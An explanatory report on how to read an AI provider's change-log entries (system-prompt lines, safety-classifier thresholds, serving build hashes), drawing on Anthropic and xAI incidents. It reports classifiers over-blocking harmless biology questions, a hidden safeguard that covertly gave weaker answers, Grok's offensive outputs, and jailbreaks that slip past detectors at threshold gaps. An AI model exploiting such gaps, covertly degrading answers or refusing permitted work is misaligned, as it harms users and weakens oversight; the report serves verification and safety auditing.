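The dates would still have been valuable. Anthropic writes that each change affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, so the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent decline. With a dated log, someone whose results with Opus 4.6 worsened on 1 April would have had two possible causes to consider, the effort default and the clearing of reasoning. Someone with an up-to-date copy who saw a new decline on 13 April could have ruled out all three changes. Users did have a partial log at the time. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that company executives first attributed the problems to deliberate changes to speed and token use, and said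 that both had been in the public changelog.

### What removing one line can and cannot show

For a test on which a prompt *P* earns an average score *S(P)*, ablation assigns line *i* the effect

$$\Delta_i = S(P) - S(P \text{ without line } i)$$

A negative value means the line lowers the score. The calculation works well if lines act independently, but Anthropic says the word limit hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes".

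Suppose a model scores 80 with neither of two lines in its prompt, 80 with either one alone, and 77 with both. Removing either line brings the score back to 80, so a tester using ablation would attribute the full three-point drop to each. A tester can also miss an effect. If two lines are both instructions to be brief, removing one may change nothing because the other is still there, and the tester may wrongly conclude that neither has an effect. With two lines, running all four combinations reveals both errors. Ten lines have 1,024 combinations, so a tester has to read the prompt first and choose the pairs that seem likely to interact.

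Since April, Anthropic has promised to run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to Claude Code's prompt, to continue the ablations, and to release riskier changes gradually. But when Cat Wu of the Claude Code team was asked in July whether the team could be completely confident that a prompt tweak improved the output, she answered, "We don't have complete confidence" (Willison, 2026, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*). She said the team was building tests for behaviours that annoy users, such as Claude telling them to go to sleep.

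The size of a diff is a poor guide to its effect. Later that month, Anthropic announced that it had removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for Opus 5 and Fable 5 with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations, whereas one short line had earlier lowered the score on one test by 3%. Some of the removed material, such as instructions on code review and verification, moved into separate files that Claude loads when it needs them. It was also already clear in April that a finding of "no measurable loss" depends on which tests the company runs.

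### How far prompts move outputs

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, set out to detect stolen prompts, and in doing so measured how strongly a prompt marks a model's answers. They used four mid-tier models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, and 250 questions from each of eight standard benchmarks. For each benchmark they wrote an original prompt, a paraphrase of it, and an unrelated prompt for a different task in the same field. They turned the answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and calculated how much of the variation in similarity between answers went with the choice of prompt:

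$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variation between prompts}}{\text{total variation}}$$

The value ranges from 0, where the choice of prompt explains none of the variation, to 1, where it explains all of it. The average was 24.4% across seven benchmarks, leaving out an eighth benchmark because of a data-loading error. On MMLU, a set of knowledge questions with standard answers, the choice of prompt explained 1.7% of the variation. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that models solve step by step, it explained 42.9%.

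These figures measure how similar the answers are, not whether they are correct. A terse solution and a patiently explained one can reach the same result and still count as different. One of the three prompts also set a different task, so the 24.4% is not an estimate for a one-line edit like the one in entry 4127. Such an edit would normally explain much less.

Chen and colleagues also scored how well their method could recognise a copied prompt from its outputs, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. On MNLI, a benchmark with short answers about whether one sentence follows from another, completely rewriting the prompt while keeping its function left Claude's score at 0.991. Adding one sentence that asked for a formal academic tone cut it from 0.978 to 0.547. The same kind of sentence made almost no difference on MMLU. A single sentence can change the answers more than a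 full rewrite does, but only on some tasks. A verifier should choose test questions that the new line could plausibly affect, since a real change may not show up in answers to questions with one standard answer.

Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, provide evidence on whether a reader can predict from the wording of an edit whether it will help or hurt. They studied edits made by software that automatically rewrites prompts to raise test scores. Their main analysis covers 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts. GPT-4o rated each prompt on features such as clarity, irrelevant material, and encouragement for the model to monitor its own reasoning. They then compared the change in each feature with the change in accuracy, adjusting for measured differences between the earlier prompts.

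Of 60 combinations of feature and task type, 11 looked significant on their own, but only two remained significant after correction for the number of tests. On tasks that require following a sequence of steps, edits that added irrelevant material were associated with accuracy about 6 percentage points lower, and edits that encouraged self-monitoring with accuracy about 6 points higher. On commonsense questions, adding irrelevant material was associated with accuracy about 3 points higher, but that result was not significant after the correction.

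The study is observational. The software often changed several features at once, and it tended to add certain instructions when a prompt was already doing badly, so Gong and Wen don't claim that the edits caused the differences. Their results give little support to general rules such as "clearer prompts score higher". A reader can often tell what a line is meant to do, and sometimes which way it will shift the answers, but finding its side effects on other tasks mostly requires testing.

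### The Grok incidents of 2025

xAI called the prompt change of 14 May 2025, after which Grok kept raising "white genocide", unauthorised. According to the company's statement, quoted by IT-Online, the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made it got around the company's review process. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February, as The Decoder (2025) notes.

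xAI started publishing Grok's prompts only after the May incident, so the public had no diff to read. With one, a reader could have predicted that Grok would give a set answer on the topic, and that would have been reason enough to object. It would have been harder to foresee that Grok would bring the topic up when users asked about something else. A log would have helped only if the deployment software wrote the entries automatically, because a person who evades review is unlikely to file one.

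By July, Grok's system prompt was public. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI added an instruction over the 4 July weekend to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". A reader could reasonably have expected more offensive answers. Days later Grok was praising Hitler, which went well beyond what most people would have predicted from that instruction.

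xAI blamed different text, the deprecated instructions that an upstream code update had reactivated on 7 July. It said the cause was independent of the underlying language model, in a statement quoted by Wccftech. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, gave other explanations. On 9 July he said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", as Engadget reported. On 12 July he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the foundation model, in a post reproduced by Maginative. These explanations can all be partly true, since a bad instruction does more damage in a model that is inclined to follow it.

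Willison found that the published history lacked at least one of the lines that xAI later quoted. Someone reading that history would naturally have suspected the "politically incorrect" line, but according to xAI, that line was not the cause, or at least not the main one.

On 15 July, xAI explained two more problems, both with the newly released Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the web and found a meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the company said it had changed the prompts and shared the details on GitHub. By xAI's account, both behaviors came from the model's reasoning and searches, so no one could have foreseen them by reading earlier diffs.

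A new prohibition added to a system prompt often means that the model had been doing the prohibited thing. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, compares such lines to warning signs, which hint that somebody once did something foolish.

### The dosage line in entry 4127

The logged line is "When asked about medication doses, answer directly; add a caution only if the dose is unusual." If it was added to fix a perceived problem, it suggests that the chatbot had been adding cautions to routine answers. The provider's stated reason, if it gives one, may confirm or contradict this.

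The line contains two instructions, to answer directly and to restrict cautions to unusual doses. A verifier can reasonably predict that the person with a headache who asks how much ibuprofen to take will get a shorter answer with fewer warnings. This predicts only the direction of any change, not its size. If the model already answered such questions directly, the line may change nothing.

The line makes the caution depend on the dose and not on the patient, but a standard dose of ibuprofen can be risky for someone with a stomach ulcer or kidney disease. A model might warn that person anyway, or it might follow the line literally and give no warning. The line also doesn't define "unusual", and it leaves unclear whether advice to see a doctor counts as a caution and whether the model should still ask about age and other medicines.

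The entry doesn't include the rest of the prompt, which could change the meaning of the new line. The published Fable prompts, for example, include a rule that Claude should not provide information about medications that could be used for self-harm if a person has mentioned emotional distress. If the prompt behind entry 4127 has a similar rule, the new line conflicts with it whenever a distressed user asks how many tablets are too many. If it has no such rule, the new line is more worrying. The verifier can't tell which from the diff, so they should first ask the provider for the full prompts from before and after the change, including any blocks the software adds for particular features.

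A test should then hold the model, the classifier threshold and the serving build fixed, and vary only the new line. If the biology classifier sometimes stops medication questions, raising the threshold to 0.60 would let more of them reach the model, and users would get more direct answers even if the new line had no effect.

The test questions should cover ordinary doses for healthy adults, ordinary doses for people who mention a risk factor, unusual doses, users in distress, and health topics other than doses. The tester needs enough questions of each kind to detect a difference large enough to matter. For each answer, the tester records whether the dose is right, whether there is a caution, and whether the case called for one. The hospital pharmacist would probably welcome fewer cautions in the first group. If cautions also disappear for the user who mentions an ulcer, the pharmacist has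 a concrete reason to keep the chatbot away from patients.

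## Interpreting a changed safety-classifier threshold

Entry 4127 records an increase in the biology classifier's threshold from 0.50 to 0.60. Such a change usually means that the provider loosened a safeguard, but in some circumstances the system is stricter even though the threshold is higher. The two numbers also don't show how many more requests now get through or how many of those are harmful.

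### What the threshold controls

The system flags a request *x* if the classifier's score for it, *s(x)*, usually between 0 and 1, is above the threshold *τ*:

$$s(x) > \tau$$

A score of 0.60 may mean only that the classifier ranks the request above one that scored 0.59, not that the request has a 60% chance of causing harm.

Three rates connect the threshold to what users experience:

$$f = \frac{\text{harmless requests flagged}}{\text{all harmless requests}} \qquad r = \frac{\text{harmful requests flagged}}{\text{all harmful requests}} \qquad \pi = \frac{\text{harmful requests}}{\text{all requests}}$$

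Here *f* is the false-positive rate, *r* is recall, and *π* is prevalence. Out of *N* requests, the number of flags is

$$F = N\left[\pi r + (1-\pi) f\right]$$

and the number of harmful requests that the system misses is *Nπ(1 − r)*. Moving the threshold changes *f* and *r*. Prevalence depends on who uses the system and what they want, and the provider can only estimate it, since an exact count of harmful requests would take a perfect classifier.

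### Entry 4127 in numbers

The figures, like the entry, are invented. Suppose the chatbot receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, so prevalence is 0.01%. Raising the threshold to 0.60 lowers the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.2% and recall from 95% to 85%. The last column of the table shows a different change, in which the provider retrains the classifier so that it better separates harmful from harmless requests.

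| Per day | Old classifier at 0.50 | Old classifier at 0.60 | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Recall | 95% | 85% | 95% |
| Harmless requests flagged | 99,990 | 19,998 | 19,998 |
| Harmful requests flagged | 950 | 850 | 950 |
| All flags | 100,940 | 20,848 | 20,948 |
| Fall in flags | | 79.3% | 79.2% |
| Harmful requests missed | 50 | 150 | 50 |

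With the old classifier, the higher threshold cuts flags by about 79% and triples the number of harmful requests that get through. A provider could truthfully announce either fact, and will probably choose to announce the drop in flags.

The change isn't obviously bad. Fewer than one flag in 100 was correct at a threshold of 0.50, and about one in 25 is correct at 0.60. For each additional harmful request that gets through, roughly 800 harmless ones no longer trigger a flag. Whether the change is justified depends on what the 100 extra missed requests are. Few people would object if they are borderline questions about toxins that any textbook answers, but a biosecurity regulator would object if even one was a serious attempt to make a pathogen more dangerous.

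The retrained classifier produces the same fall in flags without any extra misses. Someone who could count every flag would see about 20,900 a day in both cases, and the difference of 100 would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in traffic. Even if the retrained version missed every harmful request, flags would fall by 80.2% instead of 79.2%. When harmful requests are this rare, the verifier can infer almost nothing about recall from a fall in flags.

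Real classifiers make similar trade-offs, but the amount of recall they lose can differ greatly. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) used language models to detect phishing and spam in a set of public emails, aiming to flag no more than 1% of legitimate messages. With a threshold chosen in the usual way, on validation data, Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 4.0% of the legitimate emails and caught 93.8% of the phishing and spam. A more careful method, which sets the threshold from the ranked scores of 2,000 separate legitimate emails, lowered the false-positive rate to 0.8% and recall to 87.5%. For GPT-4o, the same method cut the false-positive rate from 1.5% to 0.1%, but recall fell from 88.7% to 56.4%.

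These are older models, and filtering email is easier than spotting dangerous biology. For both tasks, though, the drop in detection rate that comes with a lower false-positive rate depends on the classifier, so a verifier can't estimate it from another provider's figures.

### When a higher threshold doesn't mean fewer flags

If the classifier, its inputs and the action taken on a flag haven't changed, raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.60 can't increase the number of flags, because every score above 0.60 is also above 0.50. Recall and the false-positive rate can each only fall or stay the same. A verifier can conclude little else from these two numbers alone.

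Even then, the change may not affect any decisions. In the email tests, Claude Sonnet 4 returned only 11 different scores and GPT-4o returned ten. Neither model returned a score between 0.3 and 0.7, so moving the threshold from 0.50 to 0.60 would not have changed any decision for either one.

A retrained classifier breaks the comparison altogether. Suppose the new version ranks requests exactly as the old one did but gives each of them the square root of its old score:

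$$s_{\text{new}}(x) = \sqrt{s_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

A threshold of 0.60 on the new scale corresponds to 0.36 on the old one. The log would show an increase from 0.50 to 0.60, but the system would now also flag every request that used to score between 0.36 and 0.50. In practice, retraining also changes how requests rank, so no conversion between the two scales exists. Bista and colleagues therefore recommend that after any update to the scoring model, the operator collect new legitimate examples, score them with the new version and set the threshold again before deploying it. A provider that follows this advice will log a new threshold with nearly every new classifier, and the difference between the old and new thresholds will be meaningless.

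The inputs matter as much as the scoring. If the provider starts to score uploaded files along with typed text, flags can rise even at a higher threshold. Some traffic may also bypass the classifier entirely. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such gap, which Anthropic had disclosed in a report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on conversations that outside contractors held with its models to provide human feedback. About 50,000 people had access. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. A threshold log for those eleven months could have been correct in every entry and still given a reader no reason to suspect that some traffic was not being scored.

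The effect of a changed threshold also depends on what happens after a flag. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that in Claude Opus 5, a probe reads the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second check. A false alarm from a first-stage probe like this uses some computing time but needn't inconvenience the user. Raising the probe's threshold would therefore remove fewer blocks than flags, because the second check would have cleared many of those requests anyway. But any harmful request the probe no longer flags gets through, however good the second check is. A verifier needs to know which stage a logged threshold belongs to in order to judge who will notice the change.

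Classifiers often flag requests that the model would have refused anyway, so recall overstates the protection they add.

### Thresholds set on the wrong traffic

Providers often choose a threshold by working backwards from the false alarms they are willing to accept. They score a set *C* of harmless prompts and put the threshold at the score that only a share *α* of those prompts exceeds:

$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s(x) : x \in C\}\big)$$

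where *Q* stands for the quantile. With 200 harmless prompts and a target of 5%, about ten prompts score above the threshold. This step is called calibration, and the result is only as good as the resemblance between the 200 prompts and what users actually send.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured how badly this can go wrong. They tested four detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. All four look for signs of an attack inside the model:

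- MTK compares the model's internal representation of a prompt, layer by layer, with stored examples of harmless and malicious prompts.
- GradSafe compares gradients, which describe how training on the prompt would alter the model's weights.
- HiddenDetect looks for internal signals associated with refusal.
- A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled internal representations.

For comparison, the experiments also included a filter that only measures how unusual the text looks. All the experiments used four small open chat models and published attacks from twelve families, including translation into Zulu, persuasive rewording and strings of odd characters added to the end of a request.

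They first set each threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. When they tested MTK on other Dolly prompts with one of the models, its false-positive rate stayed close to 5%. On ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless prompts, depending on the model. The other detectors also exceeded 5% in most cases. On a second collection of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%.

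The Dolly prompts received lower scores than real ones, which put the threshold too low. The small size of the calibration set doesn't explain MTK's false-positive rate, because equally small sets of real prompts gave lower rates.

Calibrating on real prompts raised MTK's threshold and brought its false-positive rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but average detection across the twelve families on Llama-2 fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. At the earlier, lower threshold, MTK had also flagged 23.6% of harmless ToxicChat prompts. A provider that reported the detection rate from one threshold and the false-positive rate from the other would be claiming a combination of results that neither threshold produces.

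This complicates the obvious reading of entry 4127. A provider that calibrated its biology classifier on tidy example questions, then found users complaining about constant fallbacks, might raise the threshold to reach the false-positive rate it originally intended. Its log entry would look the same as one from a provider that had decided to tolerate more risk. The verifier should also ask where the new false-positive rate of 0.2% comes from. If it comes from curated prompts and the true rate on real traffic is three times as high, the system will produce about 60,800 flags a day instead of 20,800, a fall of 40% from the old level instead of 79%.

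Average recall can hide a near-total failure on one kind of attack. On Llama-3, with a threshold calibrated on real prompts, MTK caught 95.6% of AutoDAN attacks but only 0.2% of SAA attacks, which add a suffix to the request. The standard summary statistic, AUROC, does not show this failure. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, and for SAA on Llama-3 it was 0.918. Most SAA attacks outscored most harmless prompts, but almost none scored above the threshold, which only the top 5% of harmless prompts exceeded.

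On Llama-2, detection of SAA rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false-positive rate increased from 5.4% to 7.6%. The attacks MTK had missed all scored just below the threshold. A verifier therefore shouldn't assume a small change in a threshold has a small effect. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.60 could leave detection of most attacks unchanged but miss every attack of one kind.

The stored examples that MTK uses for comparison had a similar influence. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 1,600 examples with prompts built like SAA attacks and then recalibrated. Detection of SAA on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. A configuration log that covered only the detector's code and threshold would not have recorded the cause.

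The false positive rates of 12% to 27% come from research detectors on small, old models, and a large provider can calibrate on its own traffic, so these rates are not a good estimate for a commercial classifier. The attackers in the study also did not try to adapt to the detectors, so recall against a determined adversary could be worse. Any classifier can have a threshold that fits one set of prompts and not another, and a provider faces this problem again whenever its users change, for example after it launches a product for hospitals.

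### Claude Fable 5, June to September 2026

Anthropic changed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 several times in three months and described most of the changes publicly. These descriptions are more informative than log entries would have been, but a verifier can use them to answer some questions much better than others.

At launch on 9 June, classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (attempts to train a rival model on Claude's output). The apps sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and notified the user. Anthropic said it had tuned the classifiers conservatively and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

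Another hidden safeguard covered requests about developing frontier language models, such as help with training infrastructure or AI chip design. According to the system card passage that Willison (2026) quoted the day after the launch, these safeguards would "not be visible to the user" and Fable would not fall back to a different model. Claude would still answer, but less effectively. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that this would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic.

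After an outcry, Anthropic apologised in a statement, quoted by Willison, saying it had made "the wrong tradeoff". The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 records the revision under 11 June. The safeguard now triggers a fallback to an Opus model. If an API customer hasn't set up a fallback, the system blocks the request and returns a category for the refusal.

The change was to the action taken after a flag, and a log of thresholds could have missed it completely. The changelog gives no threshold, old or new. The change was big for the people affected, since someone who received a deliberately weakened answer in the first days could easily have mistaken it for Fable's best. Outsiders can also count fallbacks now that they are visible. An append-only log would have kept both descriptions, but the new one replaced the old one in the system card, so a reader who wants the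 original wording now depends on copies like Willison's.

Outsiders who counted fallbacks got very different numbers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions, and that another firm, Vals AI, recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. In a small test, seconds0 found that the classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic questions, or 36%. It blocked all the high-school biology questions but only 73% of those on virology, and none on maths or philosophy.

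These rates and Anthropic's figure of less than 5% of sessions can all be right, because each has a different denominator and most sessions aren't about biology. The test by seconds0 includes a caveat that applies to any such measurement: the provider can retune the classifier without changing the model, so the rates describe one configuration at one time.

Anthropic retuned a safety classifier after Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 past its cybersecurity safeguards and the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model on 12 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), published as the controls ended, says that a newly trained classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, which is a recall figure for that one attack. It also says that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but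 doesn't say how much more often.

In August, Anthropic reported that biology-related fallbacks had fallen by about 85%. The company had rewritten the classifier's constitution, a set of rules about which content to allow, with detailed exceptions for harmless uses. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. Anthropic says only that it verified that the new version "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, and doesn't report how often the classifier missed such requests before or after the change.

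Anthropic illustrates the update with a diagram in which requests run from harmless on the left to harmful on the right and the classifier's boundary moves right, which represents a raised threshold. The text, however, describes a better classifier that has learned finer distinctions between harmless and dual-use questions. In terms of entry 4127, the diagram matches the column with 150 misses, and the text matches the column with 50. The update may have combined a raised threshold with a better classifier.

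A reader can reasonably conclude that people with everyday health questions now see far fewer fallbacks, and anyone can check this by repeating a test like the one by seconds0. The evidence on misses is much weaker. A classifier that flags almost all biology must have a recall near 100% on plainly worded requests, so retraining could barely raise that recall but could lower it substantially. The word "generally" could describe a recall of 99% or of 85%.

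Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to flag many requests that are probably harmless. In its June post on the cybersecurity safeguards, it explains that this safety margin also protects against minor jailbreaks. A trick that gets a request slightly past the boundary reaches only harmless material. If the same holds for biology, a narrower margin would protect less against disguised requests, even if the classifier still caught every undisguised one. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to publish recall on jailbreak attempts separately from recall on other requests, both before and after the update.

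Anthropic described the 85% reduction differently in August and September. In August, it referred to all biology-related fallbacks across Anthropic's products. *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September launch page for the next model, says that the safeguards fire 85% less often "for benign requests related to elementary biology and medical questions". Both statements can be true if nearly all the original fallbacks were for such questions, or if fallbacks on more advanced biology fell by a similar proportion. A biosecurity regulator would want to know which, because more advanced biology includes some of the dual-use content that the classifier should still catch. One of the statements may also just be loosely worded.

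Anthropic published more about its cybersecurity safeguards than its biology safeguards. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 has a section on the coverage of the cyber safeguards, which reports that the classifiers' overall recall on harmful examples is at the top of the scale. The section also compares how often several models block defensive coding work, using samples of real traffic that a language model had labelled as purely defensive. A verifier can therefore consider missed harmful examples alongside wrongly blocked defensive work. The card's table of contents lists no equivalent section for biology, although Fable 5.1 was released with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5.

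Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, partly because the new policy allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Some of the drop therefore came from a decision about what to block and would have happened even if the classifier had become no more accurate.

A redefinition like this can add risk that recall doesn't show. Suppose the provider in entry 4127 decided that 500 of the 1,000 harmful requests were acceptable, and the classifier stopped flagging them. Recall on the remaining 500 could stay at 95%, yet 475 requests a day that the system used to stop would now go through. The decision might be sensible, as Anthropic's may have been, since defenders also need to find vulnerabilities, but the verifier should judge it as a change of policy.

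Evidence of actual misuse doesn't fill the gap on biology. Anthropic (2026) reports on misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse, and says that with one exception, none of the cases involved Fable or Mythos-class models. This is mildly reassuring about the launch safeguards, but the report covers only misuse Anthropic detected, and the reporting period ended within weeks of the biology update.

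### What should accompany a threshold entry

A threshold entry is informative only if the provider supplies at least the following with it:

1. **The classifier's identity.** The entry should give the version of the classifier before and after, together with any reference examples it uses, and say whether anything besides the threshold changed. If the version changed, the reader should ignore the difference between the two thresholds.
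2. **The inputs and the action.** The provider should state which text the classifier scores, which products or accounts are exempt, and what a flag triggers at each stage.
3. **The definition of harm.** If the provider moved some requests from "harmful" to "allowed" or back, it should describe them and report their numbers separately.
4. **False-positive rates at both settings.** These should come from a recent sample of real traffic, with an explanation of how the provider decided which requests were harmless.
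5. **Recall at both settings.** The provider should run the old and new settings on the same harmful test requests, and break the results down by type of harm and type of attack.
6. **Volume.** Daily requests, daily flags and an estimate of prevalence turn the rates into numbers of people and numbers of misses.

Each rate should come with the number of test cases behind it, since a recall of 85% on 20 prompts could easily be luck. Some of this material, particularly recall by type of attack, would help attackers, so the provider may have good reason to show it only to auditors.

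If the verifier has to bargain for these items, it should ask for recall at both settings first. Outsiders can estimate false positives themselves by sending a few hundred harmless questions. Recall is harder for them to estimate because they would need a collection of realistic requests for help with biological weapons, and sending those to a commercial chatbot would likely get their account banned.

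## Interpreting a new serving build hash

Entry 4127 replaces one build hash with another. Because any edit produces a completely new hash, a verifier can't tell whether an engineer corrected a typo in a code comment or switched the model to a coarser number format.

Some compilers drop comments, so a typo in a comment wouldn't always reach the finished file. But serving software often ships with Python files, which keep their comments, and Willison (2025) noticed from Anthropic's published code samples that Claude's serving layer uses Python. Some build tools also write the current time into the file, so compiling unchanged code twice gives two different hashes.

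An unchanged hash doesn't prove the system is unchanged either. The hash covers a file, and a server may read some of its settings from elsewhere when it starts. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026) compares two serving engines that both use the hardware and the context length to choose how to split long prompts. The same build can therefore run with different settings on two machines. The paper recommends recording the settings shown in the start-up log, not the ones the operator asked for.

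### What a new build can change

The core of a serving build is the inference engine, the program that generates the text. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) reports how much the choice of engine matters. The researchers ran five open models on five popular engines and a reference library, keeping the weights, prompts, number format and graphics chip (GPU) the same. They set every engine to pick the most probable token at each step.

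On the GSM8K maths problems, a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek R1 scored 78.5% with the reference library and 61.9% with the Ollama engine. A larger model, Qwen3 30B, had scores that varied between engines by no more than 0.1 points on the same problems, but by 5.3 points on a set of hard science questions.

Much of the 16.6-point gap came from Ollama's defaults. Ollama penalises tokens that have already appeared, and turning this off raised the small model's maths score by 11.7 points. Ollama also inserted an extra marker at the start of the prompt, even when set to pass the prompt through unchanged. Removing the marker raised the score by 7.4 points.

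Other differences came from optimisations most users would never notice. Several engines save their work on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it for later requests. Switching off this caching raised the small model's science score by 3.5 points in Ollama and lowered it by 0.5 in llama.cpp. When two tokens had exactly equal scores, the engine LMDeploy picked one arbitrarily, depending on timing inside the chip. After Pape and colleagues made LMDeploy follow the reference library's rule for ties, the model's science score fell by 3.5 points. Engines also add up intermediate results at different levels of precision. None of these numerical effects consistently raised or lowered scores.

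Smaller changes can also alter the text, though not necessarily for the worse. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that changing only an engine's attention backend, the code that computes how each token draws on earlier ones, altered the output for 39% to 55% of prompts.

Switching engines is a bigger change than a routine release, and Pape and colleagues tested only models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, so most new hashes in a large provider's log probably reflect changes with smaller effects. Still, the largest single effect they traced came from one default value, which an engineer could change in any release. The small reasoning model's vulnerability to jailbreaks also varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines, so a biosecurity regulator has reason to care about a new build even when the classifier threshold stays the same.

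### Three bugs in August 2025

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes the best-documented case of serving software damaging a commercial model's answers. Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs), each of which needs its own optimisations. In August and early September 2025, three overlapping bugs made some of Claude's answers worse.

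The first bug began on 5 August, when Anthropic's software started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for an upcoming million-token context window. This initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how the system spreads requests across servers (load balancing) sent many more short requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

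The routing was "sticky", so if a user's request went to the wrong server, their follow-up questions would probably go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted. Misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out two weeks later.

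The second bug was a misconfiguration that Anthropic deployed to its TPU servers on 25 August. A speed optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Someone who asked a question in English might get a Thai word in the middle of the answer, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

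Anthropic first noticed the symptom of the third bug in December 2024 and added a workaround. Claude's models computed token probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the compiler for the TPUs converted some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. Parts of the program that should have identified the same token as most probable sometimes identified different ones, and the most probable token could be dropped from the candidates.

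In late August 2025, Anthropic deployed a rewrite of the token-selection code that fixed the mismatch in precision, so the engineers removed the workaround. They didn't know that the workaround had been hiding a different fault. The code used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens quickly, and a compiler bug made that method return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

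Anthropic confirmed the effect on Haiku 3.5 and thought it probably also occurred in some requests to Opus 3 and Sonnet 4. It rolled back the code for all three models, then switched to an exact method that was slightly less efficient.

### Why the evaluations missed them

Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, and tried the change on a small group of users. These checks missed the problems users were reporting. Anthropic said one reason was that Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake, so a corrupted token in the middle of an answer may not change the final score. It also said it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

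Suppose misrouting lowered the score on affected requests by 10 points. With 0.8% of requests affected, the average would fall by 0.08 points. On a 1,000-question test with a score of about 80%, chance alone typically moves the result by about 1.3 points. Even during the worst hour, the average would have fallen by only 1.6 points, and only on a test that went through the production routing. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

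Privacy rules also slowed the investigation by restricting engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. The symptoms varied between platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. When complaints surged on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them to that day's load-balancing change.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes Mike Hearn, a Hacker News commenter who was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests (small automatic checks on individual pieces of code). He has a point about the compiler fault, since a test could have compared the approximate method with an exact one. But the test would have caught the fault only if it used the right batch size and surrounding operations.

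### Which faults a hash would have marked

Anthropic doesn't describe how it packages its software, so the table below is partly guesswork. It assumes the hash covers the compiled program that runs the model but not the software that routes requests to it.

| Change | New build hash? |
|---|---|
| 5 August: some requests go to long-context servers | Probably not, because the fault was in the routing |
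| 25 August: TPU misconfiguration | Only if the build contains the faulty setting |
| Late August: rewritten token selection | Yes |
| 29 August: load-balancing change | Probably not |

An honest entry for the rewrite would have described it as a fix for precision problems. That sounds like an improvement, so a reader would have had little reason to worry.

A log would still have helped date the deployment, since it would have preserved at least the time of registration. The postmortem gives the deployment date as 25 August in one place and 26 August in another, while Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), gives 26 August as the start of the bug.

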